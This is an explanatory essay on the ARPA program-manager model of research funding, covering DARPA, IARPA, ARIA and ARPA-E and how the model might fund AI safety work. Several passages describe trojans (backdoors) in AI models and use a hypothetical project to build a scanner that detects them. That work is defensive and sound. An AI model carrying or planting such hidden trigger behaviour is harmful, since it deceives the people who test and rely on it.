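# The ARPA program-manager model as a way to fund AI safety research

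## What is the ARPA model?

The ARPA model is a way of funding research in which an agency hires a technical expert for a few years, gives that person a budget and one ambitious goal, and lets them direct outside teams towards it. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958 and is now called DARPA. Two newer agencies use the same model: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the US intelligence agencies, and the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). All three have funded work to make artificial intelligence safer.

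The ARPA model is one way to fund a safety technology that nobody sells and that may not be possible, such as a scanner that can tell whether somebody has planted hidden behaviour in an AI model. A funder who wants that scanner could instead invite scientists to propose whatever work they think best and pay for the strongest proposals, build a laboratory and hire its own staff, or offer a prize. These approaches differ mainly in who decides what researchers try next. Under the ARPA model, the program manager ("Programme Director" at ARIA) designs the program, picks the teams and can redirect or stop them. The teams are called performers, or "Creators" at ARIA.

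### What AI safety research covers

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, detect when they don't, and limit the harm from failures and misuse. Their work ranges from defects in image classifiers to how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Four terms from the field recur in the agencies' programs.

Explainability is the study of how to show a person why an AI system produced a particular output. This is hard because a modern neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, which contain no readable list of reasons.

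An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an AI system misreads it. Faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus, for example, can make an image classifier label it an ostrich.

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A classifier might read every road sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, and testing would miss the fault because ordinary test images have no sticker.

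Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The proof covers every case within the specification, not just those somebody tested, but it guarantees nothing about what the specification leaves out.

The ARPA model starts from a stated goal, so it matters how easily a funder can define success. Success against trojans is fairly easy to define, because a scanner either finds them or doesn't. It is much harder to say when an explanation is good enough.

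### Three agencies

The US Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, set up ARPA four months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Windham and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA—The Innovation Icon*, write that the agency's purpose has changed several times since. President Eisenhower gave it three jobs: space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. Most of the space work soon went to NASA, and the other two jobs eventually moved elsewhere in the Defense Department. In the early 1960s ARPA also began some smaller technical programs, including the computing work under J. C. R. Licklider that produced the ARPANET, the basis for the internet. The agency was renamed DARPA, with a "D" for "Defense", in 1972, became ARPA again in 1993 and went back to DARPA in 1996.

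In 2019, according to Windham and Van Atta, DARPA had about a hundred program managers, roughly a hundred other government employees and a budget of $3.427 billion. A manager may run several programs at once, so DARPA probably has well over a hundred programs. DARPA reports that its enacted budget has since grown to $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

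IARPA dates from the mid-2000s and belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It has no operational mission and does not deploy anything itself. According to IARPA's *Organization* page (2013), the intelligence agencies are the customers that should adopt its results. Its size is hard to state because ODNI will not disclose any currently classified figures within the $81.9 billion request for all national intelligence work, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Congressional aides quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* said in July 2026 that ODNI as a whole had little more than half of the 2,000 or so employees it had when President Trump's second term began.

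IARPA is still starting programs. In April 2026 it announced five, all of them about AI (IARPA, 2026). Their stated aims are to extract intelligence from sources such as geospatial imagery and online video, and to get tools to the agencies faster, which are different aims from making AI safer. The emphasis on speed is also somewhat at odds with the agency's older description of itself, in which it promised to take risks "rather than going for quick wins or sure bets".

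ARIA is the youngest of the three. Parliament passed the Act that created it in 2022, and techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA* put the government's initial backing at £800 million. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the agency had 86 staff and 15 programmes on 31 March 2026, and those programmes supported more than 200 Creator teams. It spent £152.3 million of a permitted £183.9 million that year, about five times the previous year's spending. ARIA's managers regard the underspend as normal because they adjust funding as results come in and do not try to use up the limit. In February 2026 Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, became ARIA's chief executive.

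None of the three agencies is dedicated to AI safety, so safety has to compete for a program manager's attention with everything else they might fund. ARIA's programmes include one on engineering mitochondria and one on durable protection against respiratory viruses, and DARPA's national security work has ranged from stealth aircraft to the beginnings of the internet. DSIT, the British science ministry, allocated £184 million to ARIA for 2025/26 and £66 million to the AI Security Institute, a government body that works only on AI risks.

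### The parts of the model

DARPA's program managers usually serve for three to five years, so about a quarter of them leave every year. IARPA sets the same limit to bring in what its *Our Program Managers* calls "fresh thinking and new perspectives". This turnover means the agencies must recruit often, which is difficult because government pay is lower than industry pay and recruits from companies must usually resign first. Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, adds that professors worry about leaving their graduate students. When a manager leaves in the middle of a program, a successor decides whether and how to continue it. Programs therefore depend heavily on recruitment, and IARPA's rule is to start a program only when it has both a powerful idea and an exceptional person to run it.

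The programs are also short. A typical DARPA program lasts three to five years and has specific technical objectives and a budget of tens of millions of dollars. DARPA can still work on problems that take longer. Windham and Van Atta point out that the agency often follows a successful program with another in the same area, usually with a new manager and a harder goal, and that stealth aircraft and computer networking both came out of such a series of programs. But follow-on programs are never automatic, and someone has to argue for each one.

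DARPA has no laboratories, and outside organisations do all the research it funds. At ARIA, universities received 38.3% of the research money awarded in 2025–26, not-for-profit organisations 28.5%, companies 21.4% and public bodies 11.5%. Because an agency without laboratories has no permanent researchers to pay, it can abandon a line of work much more easily. It can also back several approaches at once, and DARPA managers often fund teams with competing ideas inside one program, bring them together to share results, and see which ideas work.

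A DARPA manager who wants to start a program needs approval only from the office director and the agency director. The manager then writes the call for proposals and selects the performers. Technical reviewers sometimes advise, but the manager is accountable for the choice, and no panel of scientists votes on it. There is still outside scrutiny. IARPA commits in its presentation slides to independent testing of results, and ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* lists peer review among the critical elements of how IARPA runs a program.

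How much freedom a program manager has depends on who is above them. Windham and Van Atta write that Anthony Tether, DARPA's longest-serving director, tended to supervise his managers closely enough to raise doubts about whether the agency still worked from the bottom up. Windham reports that some directors have let managers depart from a program's original milestones, while others have demanded formal approval for each change. At the other extreme, ARPA's deputy director William Godel ran Project AGILE, a classified program in support of the Vietnam War, for years while the agency's directors knew little about what it was doing. Charles Herzfeld, one of those directors, later called it "an abysmal failure, a glorious failure". AGILE was an operational program looking for quick fixes, so it is a poor guide to how research programs usually go, but it does show that the model needs superiors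 who are willing and able to look closely at a manager's work.

The last part is tolerance of failure. If no DARPA program ever failed, the agency's own people would conclude that they had been too timid. IARPA accepts failure as long as it isn't caused by a lack of technical or programmatic integrity and the team fully documents the results. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that about 70% of the agency's efforts ended in a successful transfer to an intelligence agency. He said the right figure was 50%, because a higher one meant that the problems were too easy.

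This is a sensible attitude to risky research, but it makes the agencies hard to judge. If half of all programs should fail, one failed program is weak evidence against the person who ran it. Matheny wanted failures to come from ambition, not mismanagement, and someone has to tell which it was. DARPA has no separate evaluation office, so this job falls largely to the program managers and their office directors. Congress, the Defense Department's inspector general and the White House budget office oversee the agency from outside.

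### One idea, two funders

A hypothetical example shows how the ARPA model differs from an ordinary grant. A university researcher suspects that a trojan leaves traces in the numbers inside a neural network, and that software could use them to find the trojan without seeing the trigger. She needs money for students and computers.

She might apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research in American universities. Other scientists would review her proposal against competing ones. Windham notes that such reviews also weigh applicants' past work, which favors established researchers over newcomers. If she wins the grant, she decides what to pursue, and after a year she may leave the traces for something more interesting that she noticed along the way. If she ends with two papers, a trained student and a method that works on small models, that counts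 as a success under the grant. Nobody at the NSF had decided that a trojan scanner was needed, and nobody there has the job of checking whether her method beats another laboratory's.

At DARPA, the same idea may begin with a conversation. Program managers spend much of their time talking to researchers, and DARPA urges applicants to contact them in an office-wide call for proposals. The call rules out work that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements". A manager who likes the idea might pay for a small trial project, which DARPA calls a seedling. DARPA says that seedlings move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". If the trial goes well, the manager may propose a full program. The program's goal is the scanner, and the researcher's idea is one possible way to achieve it, so she has to compete for a place, perhaps against people who think her traces are an accident of small models.

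Suppose she gets into the program along with four other teams. They attack the same problem by different methods and meet occasionally to compare results. The manager follows her work closely and may suggest that she drop one part and borrow another team's data. If her method falls behind, the manager can end her funding and move the money to a team that is ahead. The program might then produce a working scanner that doesn't use her idea. DARPA would count that as a success, though she might well disagree.

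Review panels and program managers tend to make different mistakes. A panel can turn down a strange idea that one enthusiast would have backed, and a field funded this way may produce many papers around a problem without anyone assembling a solution. A program manager who misunderstands the problem can send five teams in the wrong direction for years. Using different methods protects against a bad method, but less against a bad goal, since all five teams share the same goal.

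The grant therefore seems better when nobody yet knows what to aim for, and the program when someone can describe what they want and recognise it when it arrives. The two also depend on each other. Windham and Van Atta say that the NSF's lack of fixed technical goals is not a defect, and that DARPA draws on the knowledge and trained researchers that university science supplies. A manager who wanted a trojan scanner would need people who already understood trojans, and many of them would have trained on ordinary grants.

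## How does a program run from first pitch to last day?

A program starts when the agency hires its manager, often long before any research team gets paid. What happens next varies a good deal. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) traced the origins of nine DARPA programs and found no single process. Ideas came from researchers, military officials, advisers and companies as well as from managers, and some directors steered much more than others. Most of the nine date from periods that Cheney and Van Atta consider atypical, so they are not a fair sample of the agency's programs. The sequence below fits DARPA's research-oriented offices best, since the offices that develop weapons and other large systems more often get their goals from above.

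### The hiring pitch

Applicants to DARPA bring an idea for a program. In the Information Innovation Office, which handles much of the agency's AI research, the office director first discusses the idea with the candidate. If it seems promising, the candidate writes one or two short paragraphs on what they want to do, how people do it today and what is new about their approach. DARPA (2024) illustrates the last point with the transporter from *Star Trek*. Anyone can say what a transporter would do and how people manage without one, but the pitch would fail because nobody has any idea how to build it.

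The office director sends the draft back with criticism, partly to improve it and partly to see how the candidate takes feedback. The candidate also has to show that they have other ideas. They then interview with program managers and the office's leaders, and finally meet the agency's director, who can still say no. According to Cheney and Van Atta, Anthony Tether made every hiring decision himself when he was director, and often sent candidates away with more questions to answer.

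DARPA has traditionally given little weight to management experience when hiring program managers. Joshua Elliott, who ran AI programs there from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the agency wanted people with big ideas, drive and the ability to communicate. He trained as a theoretical physicist and has never taken a computer science class. He thinks he took too long to learn how much of the job is managing people. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) quotes Stefanie Tompkins, an office director, as saying that 30% of new managers turn out to be "amazing" and that nobody knows beforehand which 30%.

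DARPA can hire very quickly. Ranka (2019), in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, writes that he became a program manager three weeks after his interview with the director. In a more extreme case, a candidate visited on a Wednesday, met the director that Friday, and had a security clearance, a badge and a working office by Monday. DARPA can hire this fast partly because Congress has, since 1998, let it appoint a limited number of scientists and engineers without the open competition that civil-service rules normally require. A new manager's first contract lasts two years, and DARPA may decline to renew it. The manager's badge shows the date their time at the agency ends.

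IARPA asks for a similar pitch, of no more than two pages, but its hiring looks more like ordinary government recruitment. According to an undated ODNI job advertisement, candidates can expect a selection within 60 days of the closing date. They must be able to get a Top Secret clearance and must write short essays, including one on how they would help advance the President's executive orders.

DARPA, like IARPA, starts no program without a suitable manager, so the supply of managers limits which AI safety programs can exist. In December 2024, DARPA's Information Innovation Office was shorter of AI managers than of any other kind, because so many organisations want the same people. It had enough people who could apply AI to a problem, but it wanted people to think about whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, poses an existential risk, and how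 to defend against AI agents "run amok".

### From an idea to an approved program

A new program manager still has to get a program approved, which Ranka says can take from a few weeks to years. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, describes arriving with a general brief to apply machine learning to robots. DARPA first gave him two programs that were ending. He spent six months watching their field tests and asking questions, worked out what was holding the robots back, and proposed three programs of his own.

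The idea often changes between the pitch and the program. Elliott was hired on a pitch about AI for scientific modelling, but the first big program he describes launching was about AI that could understand and coach a small team of people. His original idea became a program later, after a couple of small pilots. He reckons that nine times out of ten a manager ends up running a modified version of the pitch or something different.

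Pilots, or seedlings, give a manager evidence to show the director. In one of Cheney and Van Atta's cases, a pilot tested topological data analysis, a mathematical technique for finding patterns in the shape of large data sets. It found patterns that existing methods had missed, and the manager, Benjamin Mann, used this result to win approval for a full multiyear program. A seedling doesn't have to solve the problem. Ranka says the manager needs at least one approach worked out in enough detail to estimate the cost and schedule, and to be reasonably confident that asking other people for solutions won't waste their time. But the program should stay open to other approaches.

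The manager also has to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for every proposed program. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
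5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final "exams" that would show success?

For AI safety, the eighth question is probably the most demanding. Even for a trojan scanner, where success is fairly easy to define, the manager has to say how many hidden triggers it must find, in what kinds of model, and with how many false alarms. Ranka uses the questions to find out whether somebody has thought a program through. They can't predict whether it will succeed, and he doesn't think anything can. In The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, Bob Douglass, another former DARPA manager, calls the questions a first filter rather than commandments.

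Jason Matheny, the former IARPA director, said in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* that none of these questions covers whether someone else would do the work anyway. That matters for AI safety because AI companies have their own reasons to fix some of the faults a program might target. The questions also don't cover how other people might misuse a successful technology, and Matheny added several at IARPA that do. How long would it take a rival state or a terrorist group to turn this into a weapon? If someone stole or copied it, would we regret having developed it? Can we build the defence before the offence, or at least alongside it?

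At DARPA, the office director, who can veto a program, usually coaches the manager first. The manager then presents to the Tech Council, which questions the technical case. Kling quotes one account in *Every program at DARPA is intensely technically scrutinized by the tech council* that says the council can only advise the director. The director and deputy director make the final decision, which DARPA says avoids the lowest-common-denominator choices that committees sometimes make. IARPA's process is similar, with the office director as gatekeeper. Matheny compares the pitch to a cross between a dissertation defence and a meeting with a venture capitalist. He thinks an ARPA program should probably have between a 5% and 50% chance of success, and admits that this leads the agencies to pass over important but easy problems. Many neglected safety problems may be of this kind.

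A director can also attach conditions. Heilmeier refused to let DARPA's prototype stealth aircraft go ahead unless the Air Force, which saw little value in it, backed it. The Pentagon's head of research had to negotiate a deal with the Air Force's leaders before work could begin.

ARIA does more of this in public. A Programme Director first publishes an "opportunity space", which describes a broad area where they think a breakthrough is possible and too few people are looking for one. They then publish a "programme thesis", which sets out a specific goal and the argument for it, and invite comments before opening the call for funding. DARPA managers also consult researchers, through workshops and requests for information, but they make the main argument to their superiors. Publishing the thesis seems to be an improvement, because outsiders can criticize the goal while it is still easy to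 change.

### The public call and the contracts

Once the director approves a program, the manager writes a public call for proposals, known in American agencies as a Broad Agency Announcement. It states the goal, the measures of success, the rules and the timetable. At DARPA, according to Ranka, the call usually takes about a month to write and clear, applicants have 45 to 60 days to respond, evaluation takes two months, and contracts take another three. He puts the total at about six months, although his figures add up to closer to eight. Either would be quick for a government agency, but would still take up a large part of the few years a manager serves.

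The call normally divides the program into technical areas (TAs), and teams apply to work in one or more of them. Elliott's program on AI teammates had three. One was for teams building the AI agents, and another for psychologists and social scientists who study how people work together. The third went to a single team, which built a test bed inside a video game, designed the experiments and evaluated the agents. This arrangement lets specialists concentrate on what they are good at, but the areas depend on each other, so if nobody sends a good enough proposal for one, the manager has to fill the gap some other way.

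Choosing the performers is laborious. Jackel had perhaps a hundred proposals to read, and typically received five to ten times as many as he could fund. A good proposal takes several people about a month, and he found it painful to see how much effort had gone into ones that were bound to lose. Later managers have reduced this wasted effort by asking for short white papers first and encouraging only the likelier applicants to submit full proposals. Jackel and a handful of other government employees reviewed and ranked the proposals, and the agency director told them how far down the list they could fund. In Elliott's time, the manager proposed a selection, which the office's leaders had to approve.

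DARPA sometimes overrules expert reviewers. An engineer once proposed a new armour that he said would make military vehicles five times as likely to survive roadside bombs. The experts called the idea crazy and said a factor of two was probably the limit. DARPA says it funded the work anyway and survivability rose by a factor of ten. But DARPA chose this example, and it doesn't say how often the experts turned out to be right.

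IARPA keeps more distance from applicants. According to IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its managers will not meet organisations to discuss their responses once a program's call opens. Government-sponsored research centres cannot bid, because they may have access to privileged information. Many of IARPA's independent testers come from such centres, so the rule also helps keep testers and performers apart.

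Both American agencies can use an unusual kind of contract called an Other Transaction. Ordinary defence contracts have detailed accounting and procurement rules. Large contractors have whole departments to handle them, but small companies often can't afford to comply. In 1989 Congress let DARPA set most of those rules aside for research, and in 1994 it extended that power to prototypes. The contract for the first phase of Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft, described in two pages what the aircraft should do, including flying at 60,000 feet and staying up for 24 hours. The only firm requirement was a price of no more than $10 million per aircraft, and the contractor decided how to meet it.

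Most of DARPA's contracts are still fairly traditional, and universities usually receive grants or cooperative agreements. So the special powers matter mainly for reaching groups that would otherwise refuse to deal with the government, possibly including AI start-ups. IARPA is using prototype agreements of this kind for the five AI programs it announced in April 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*.

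### Who marks the exams?

Once the work begins, the manager's bosses rarely intervene. Ranka compares the manager to a chief executive and the agency's directors to a board. Jackel reported to senior management about once a year for each program and had almost full autonomy in between.

The performers get much closer supervision. Elliott describes meetings every six months with as many as 200 people, working-group calls five times a week, and site visits where he spent a whole day reviewing one team's work. Jackel, who knew more about machine learning than about robots, suggested ways for teams to use learning to improve their robots' behaviour. His predecessor had warned him that people who depend on a manager for money treat him like a king. Jackel found that they never contradicted him, so he had to discount much of what they told him.

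That is awkward if the same manager also judges the results. Jackel helped plan the field tests of his robots and enjoyed being in the desert with them. His training as an experimental physicist surely helped. But he had also proposed the programs, advised the teams and reported on progress to his superiors, so he had plenty of reasons to hope the robots did well.

IARPA deals with this by paying a separate test and evaluation team. These teams usually come from research centres with stable government funding, which Matheny says can tell the truth without worrying about irritating the agency. When he said this, he was head of RAND, one of the organisations he praises. CASL, a language research centre at the University of Maryland, provided test and evaluation expertise for three IARPA programs, including Babel, which developed search technology for spoken language. In 2017 IARPA was spending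 about a quarter of its budget on testing and evaluation, and Nextgov's *IARPA Leader Rethinks How to Get the Biggest Bang for Research Funds* (2017) reported that it had hired a chief of testing the year before. For its forecasting programs, IARPA compared teams' predictions with events as they happened, so no one could fit a theory to past events. It later built TrojAI, its program on trojans, around independent testing too.

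A program usually runs in phases, and each phase ends with a go/no-go decision on whether a team or a whole strand of work gets money for the next one. DARPA managers write the milestones in advance. Under Matheny, IARPA reviewed its contracts every six months. It pays performers a year at a time, and later periods depend on performance, priorities and available funds. This can be hard on universities. When one university asked for money up front to cover a student's entire PhD, IARPA referred it to the same rule.

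Stopping the work is contractually simple. DARPA cuts the contract back to the work already done plus a final report. DARPA ended ALASA, a program to launch small satellites from aircraft, at the end of 2015 after tests showed the fuel was dangerously volatile. Commercial launches were also getting cheaper, so success would have been worth less. ARIA has the same freedom and has used it to cancel a technical area of its Safeguarded AI programme.

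### When is it worth stopping a project early?

Suppose an agency has £50 million and can fund ten teams at £5 million each. Each team has a 10% chance of success, so on average one will succeed. Now suppose the agency splits each project into a £1 million phase and a £4 million phase, with a test in between. The test passes 80% of the projects that would succeed with full funding and 20% of the others.

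Of every 100 teams that start, 10 are good and 90 are bad. Eight of the good teams and 18 of the bad ones pass the test, so 26 go on to the second phase. The first phase costs £100 million for 100 teams and the second costs £104 million for 26, which averages £2.04 million for each team that starts. With £50 million, the agency can start about 24.5 teams. Since 8% of the teams that start are good and pass the test, it can expect 1.96 successes, nearly twice as many as before.

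The result depends heavily on how well the test separates good projects from bad ones. If it passes half of each, the cost per starting team rises to £3 million, only 16.7 teams can start, and expected successes fall to 0.83. That is worse than having no test, because the agency has spent £1 million on each project it stopped, and the remaining teams are no more likely to succeed than the original group.

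| Design | Teams that start | Teams that finish | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Test passes 80% of good projects, 20% of bad | 24.5 | 6.4 | 1.96 |
| Same test, but testing takes a quarter of the budget | 18.4 | 4.8 | 1.47 |
| Test passes 50% of good projects, 50% of bad | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.83 |

The example assumes that a wrongly stopped project is lost for good, that bad projects never succeed, and that a fifth of the money is enough to learn something. It also assumes that the 25th team is as promising as the first. The number of proposals Jackel received suggests that there would be enough applicants, but the extra teams would come from lower on his list. Testing is free in every row except the third, which uses IARPA's figure of a quarter of the budget. Even there, the gain from the good test is well above its cost.

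A test needn't be very accurate to help. If it passes 80% of the good projects, it increases the expected number of successes as long as it also stops a little over a quarter of the bad ones. Harsh tests are riskier, because one that stops 90% of the bad projects but also 70% of the good ones leaves the agency with 1.01 expected successes, almost the same as with no test. This is a real danger with ambitious research, which often looks unimpressive after a year. A manager who can't design an informative test would therefore do better to fund fewer teams to the end.

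In practice, DARPA seems to stop much less work than in the main example, where the agency drops 74% of its teams halfway. Benjamin Reinhardt, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020), says only 10% of DARPA's projects end early. Perhaps the managers' tests are not good enough to justify stopping more, or perhaps managers prefer to redirect a struggling team. It would be useful to know which explanation is right, because the willingness to stop funding is a large part of DARPA's reputation.

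Milestones can also fail to reveal a good reason to stop. Elliott spent $10 million or $12 million over four years on software that extracted causal relationships from text, using hand-built language processing. When large language models arrived, he replaced the old system with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well on the first attempt and sometimes much better. He regards this as his own technical failure because he did not foresee how fast the field would move. Checking whether his teams were meeting their targets might not have warned him, because the problem came from outside the program. Any four-year AI safety program takes the same risk. Elliott saved his program because he could change its methods without asking a panel to approve a new proposal.

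### The last day

The manager is also responsible for transition, which means getting the results to someone who will use them after the program ends. DARPA now has a Transition Council, which can approve extra money for programs that have achieved their technical goal. But one manager, Matt Hepburn, says transition may take five or ten years, by which time the person who started the program has usually left.

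Managers know this from the start, and it pushes them to take on a lot. Elliott says that once managers have sold one program, they are already thinking about the next. He thinks he took on too much himself, and says that a manager trying to look after, for example, eight programs and fourteen transitions at once will start to miss things, however good the support staff are.

Some managers leave to work on the technology they funded. Mann left DARPA in 2010 and became a vice president of Ayasdi, a new company built on topological data analysis. Such a move may be one of the better ways to keep an idea in development, but it also means a manager may be funding a field in which he will later look for work.

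DARPA thinks handing a program to a successor helps, because a newcomer has no loyalty to the old ideas or performers and will find it easier to drop what isn't working. It also thinks long memories can do harm, because people who remember a failure may insist something is impossible after new tools have made it feasible. Cheney and Van Atta are less sure, and say the agency's flexibility, though a strength, comes with a weak institutional memory.

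## How strong is the evidence that the model works?

Weak institutional memory also makes it hard to tell whether the model works. Most accounts of DARPA's results are histories of programs that went well. The best statistics come from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), an agency within the US Department of Energy that Congress modeled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. DARPA's own AI programs provide some further evidence, but it is mixed.

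### Case histories

Stealth aircraft are one of the nine cases that Cheney and Van Atta studied. In 1974 a Pentagon official named Chuck Myers suggested to Robert Moore, the deputy director of a DARPA office, building a combat aircraft that enemy radar could hardly detect. Moore gave the job to Ken Perko, a program manager who had worked on hard-to-detect drones for the Air Force. Perko asked aircraft makers for ideas, and most offered only slight improvements. DARPA hadn't approached Lockheed, which it didn't think of as a maker of tactical aircraft, but Lockheed heard about the project and asked to take part without pay. Lockheed won the contract for the prototype, Have Blue, which flew successfully in 1977. The Air Force had 59 of the resulting F-117A aircraft by 1990 and used them against heavily defended targets in the 1991 Gulf War.

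There is a good argument that DARPA made the difference here, since the reluctant Air Force gave its backing only if the money came from outside its existing programs. But the case is weaker evidence for empowering program managers, because the idea came from the Pentagon, Perko's boss assigned it to him, and senior officials in two administrations pushed it through. Benjamin Mann's program on topological data analysis fits the usual story better, because Mann argued for it himself, but the start-up that came out of it is much harder to value than a fleet of aircraft.

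Both cases also suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from what lasted long enough or did well enough to be studied. Suppose an agency runs 200 programs, ten of them change the world, and a historian finds that nine of those ten had a bold, independent manager. If 180 of the 200 programs had such a manager, then these managers were just as common among the other 190, and having one doesn't explain why the ten succeeded. To learn whether the manager matters, the historian would have to study those 190 programs too, and few people write about them.

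Cheney and Van Atta say they chose cases on which information was easy to get, including some where they knew the people involved, and that they usually relied on one interview per case. They also note that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures. Several interviewees described their own program as atypical.

Studying the failures still wouldn't show what would have happened without DARPA. Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA program manager quoted in The Learning Agency's article on ARPA failures, thinks almost every DARPA program achieves something scientifically. He would call a program a failure if the NSF or the National Institutes of Health could have got the same results with the same money. This seems to be the right test, but a case history can't show what those agencies would have achieved with the money.

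People disagree about which programs succeeded. Cheney and Van Atta call Have Blue highly successful. An expert in the Learning Agency's article says it missed its goal, because both test aircraft were lost, but was still worthwhile. Success rates such as the 70% that Jason Matheny gave for IARPA depend heavily on how programs like this are classified.

### What happens when managers overrule reviewers?

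ARPA-E is easier to study than DARPA because its records let researchers compare program managers' choices with reviewers' scores. Outside experts score every full proposal, as they would at an ordinary grant agency, but the program manager can ignore the scores. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records to study how managers use this freedom. They examined 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, and 165 finished projects that had received $393 million in total.

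Goldstein and Kearney compared the projects that managers funded with those that would have been funded on reviewers' scores alone. One program on batteries for electric vehicles, for instance, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so they labelled any funded project outside the nine highest-scoring proposals "promoted". Across all the programs, 55% of the finished projects were promoted. If managers had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%, so the reviewers had some influence, but not much.

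Managers tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer loved, and a hostile review from another did little to deter them. They also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative", a word that appeared in only 2% of reviews. This supports the claim that program managers will back strange ideas that a committee would reject. These are only correlations, though, and the managers may have been responding to something else about the proposals.

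The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. This result is rough because there were only 165 projects. The estimates are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to lead to a paper. Projects that had received an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so hostile reviewers may sometimes have been right.

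A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows whether the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down did better or worse than the ones they promoted. Goldstein and Kearney's study therefore shows that managers choose differently from panels, with no obvious short-term harm, but not that they choose better. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

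Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that managers often change projects once they are under way, especially the deadlines, and respond more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that managers had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up at a similar size. The managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have made the results worse.

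The 2024 data suggest that extensions outweighed cuts. The average project was supposed to last 2.2 years but lasted 2.7, and its budget grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. According to Benjamin Reinhardt, only 10% of DARPA projects end early, which fits this pattern. Managers at both agencies can stop projects, but they seem to spend more of their time trying to rescue them.

### Did the funded companies do better?

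*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with three other groups. The first group were companies that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, which suggests that they came close to winning. The second had received money from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), a more conventional funder in the same department. The third were the remaining companies in a data set of 1,287 American clean-technology start-ups. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, and repeated the analysis on a smaller sample of closely matched companies.

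The table gives the matched results, converted from Goldstein and colleagues' regression coefficients. Each figure is relative to similar start-ups in the "everybody else" group, which is set to 1. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Group | Patents filed, 2011–2014 | Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by ARPA-E | 2.2* | 1.9 |
| Rejected by ARPA-E | 0.6 | 0.1* |
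| Funded by EERE | 0.8 | 1.8* |

The patent result is the strongest number in ARPA-E's favour. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.2, but even 1.5 would be a substantial advantage. Government money alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because EERE's start-ups also got government money and didn't patent more than other companies.

It is less clear what ARPA-E did to bring this about. Its managers might have helped the companies invent more, or they might have picked companies that would have invented more anyway. Before the awards, 56% of the winners had filed a patent, compared with 38% of the rejected applicants. The researchers adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for qualities that only the manager had noticed. ARPA-E also advertises its patents, so managers may simply have encouraged companies to file them. Goldstein and colleagues say they can't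 separate these explanations because ARPA-E did not choose the winners at random. If the managers are only good at picking inventive companies, that skill would still be useful, since venture capitalists find it hard too.

The study showed no clear advantage for ARPA-E companies over ordinary start-ups in venture capital, survival, or the chance of a sale or stock-market listing, but its sample of 25 was too small to establish whether ARPA-E made a difference to business success. The ARPA-E companies raised 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, and the real ratio could be anything from 0.7 to 5.1.

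The choice of comparison group matters most. The rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar start-ups that had never applied, so ARPA-E looks excellent when its awardees are compared with the rejected applicants but unremarkable when they are compared with the other start-ups. Companies that apply to ARPA-E may have riskier or more expensive plans than most, and the award may help them catch up. Or the managers may have turned away the companies with poor prospects.

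According to Physics Today (2020), ARPA-E's managers and Goldstein agreed that the agency was doing what it was designed to do, and that other programs and market incentives would have to bring its inventions to market. That is reasonable, but it limits what can be claimed for the model, because the evidence is mainly about producing inventions rather than getting people to use them.

### The official reviews

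Congress has twice had the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, examine ARPA-E. After a two-year review, the first committee concluded that ARPA-E "is not failing and is not in need of reform". It found, according to Physics Today, that a quarter of projects or their teams had received follow-on funding, half had published their results in peer-reviewed journals and 13% had obtained patents. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because we don't know how many similar projects would have achieved the same with ordinary grants.

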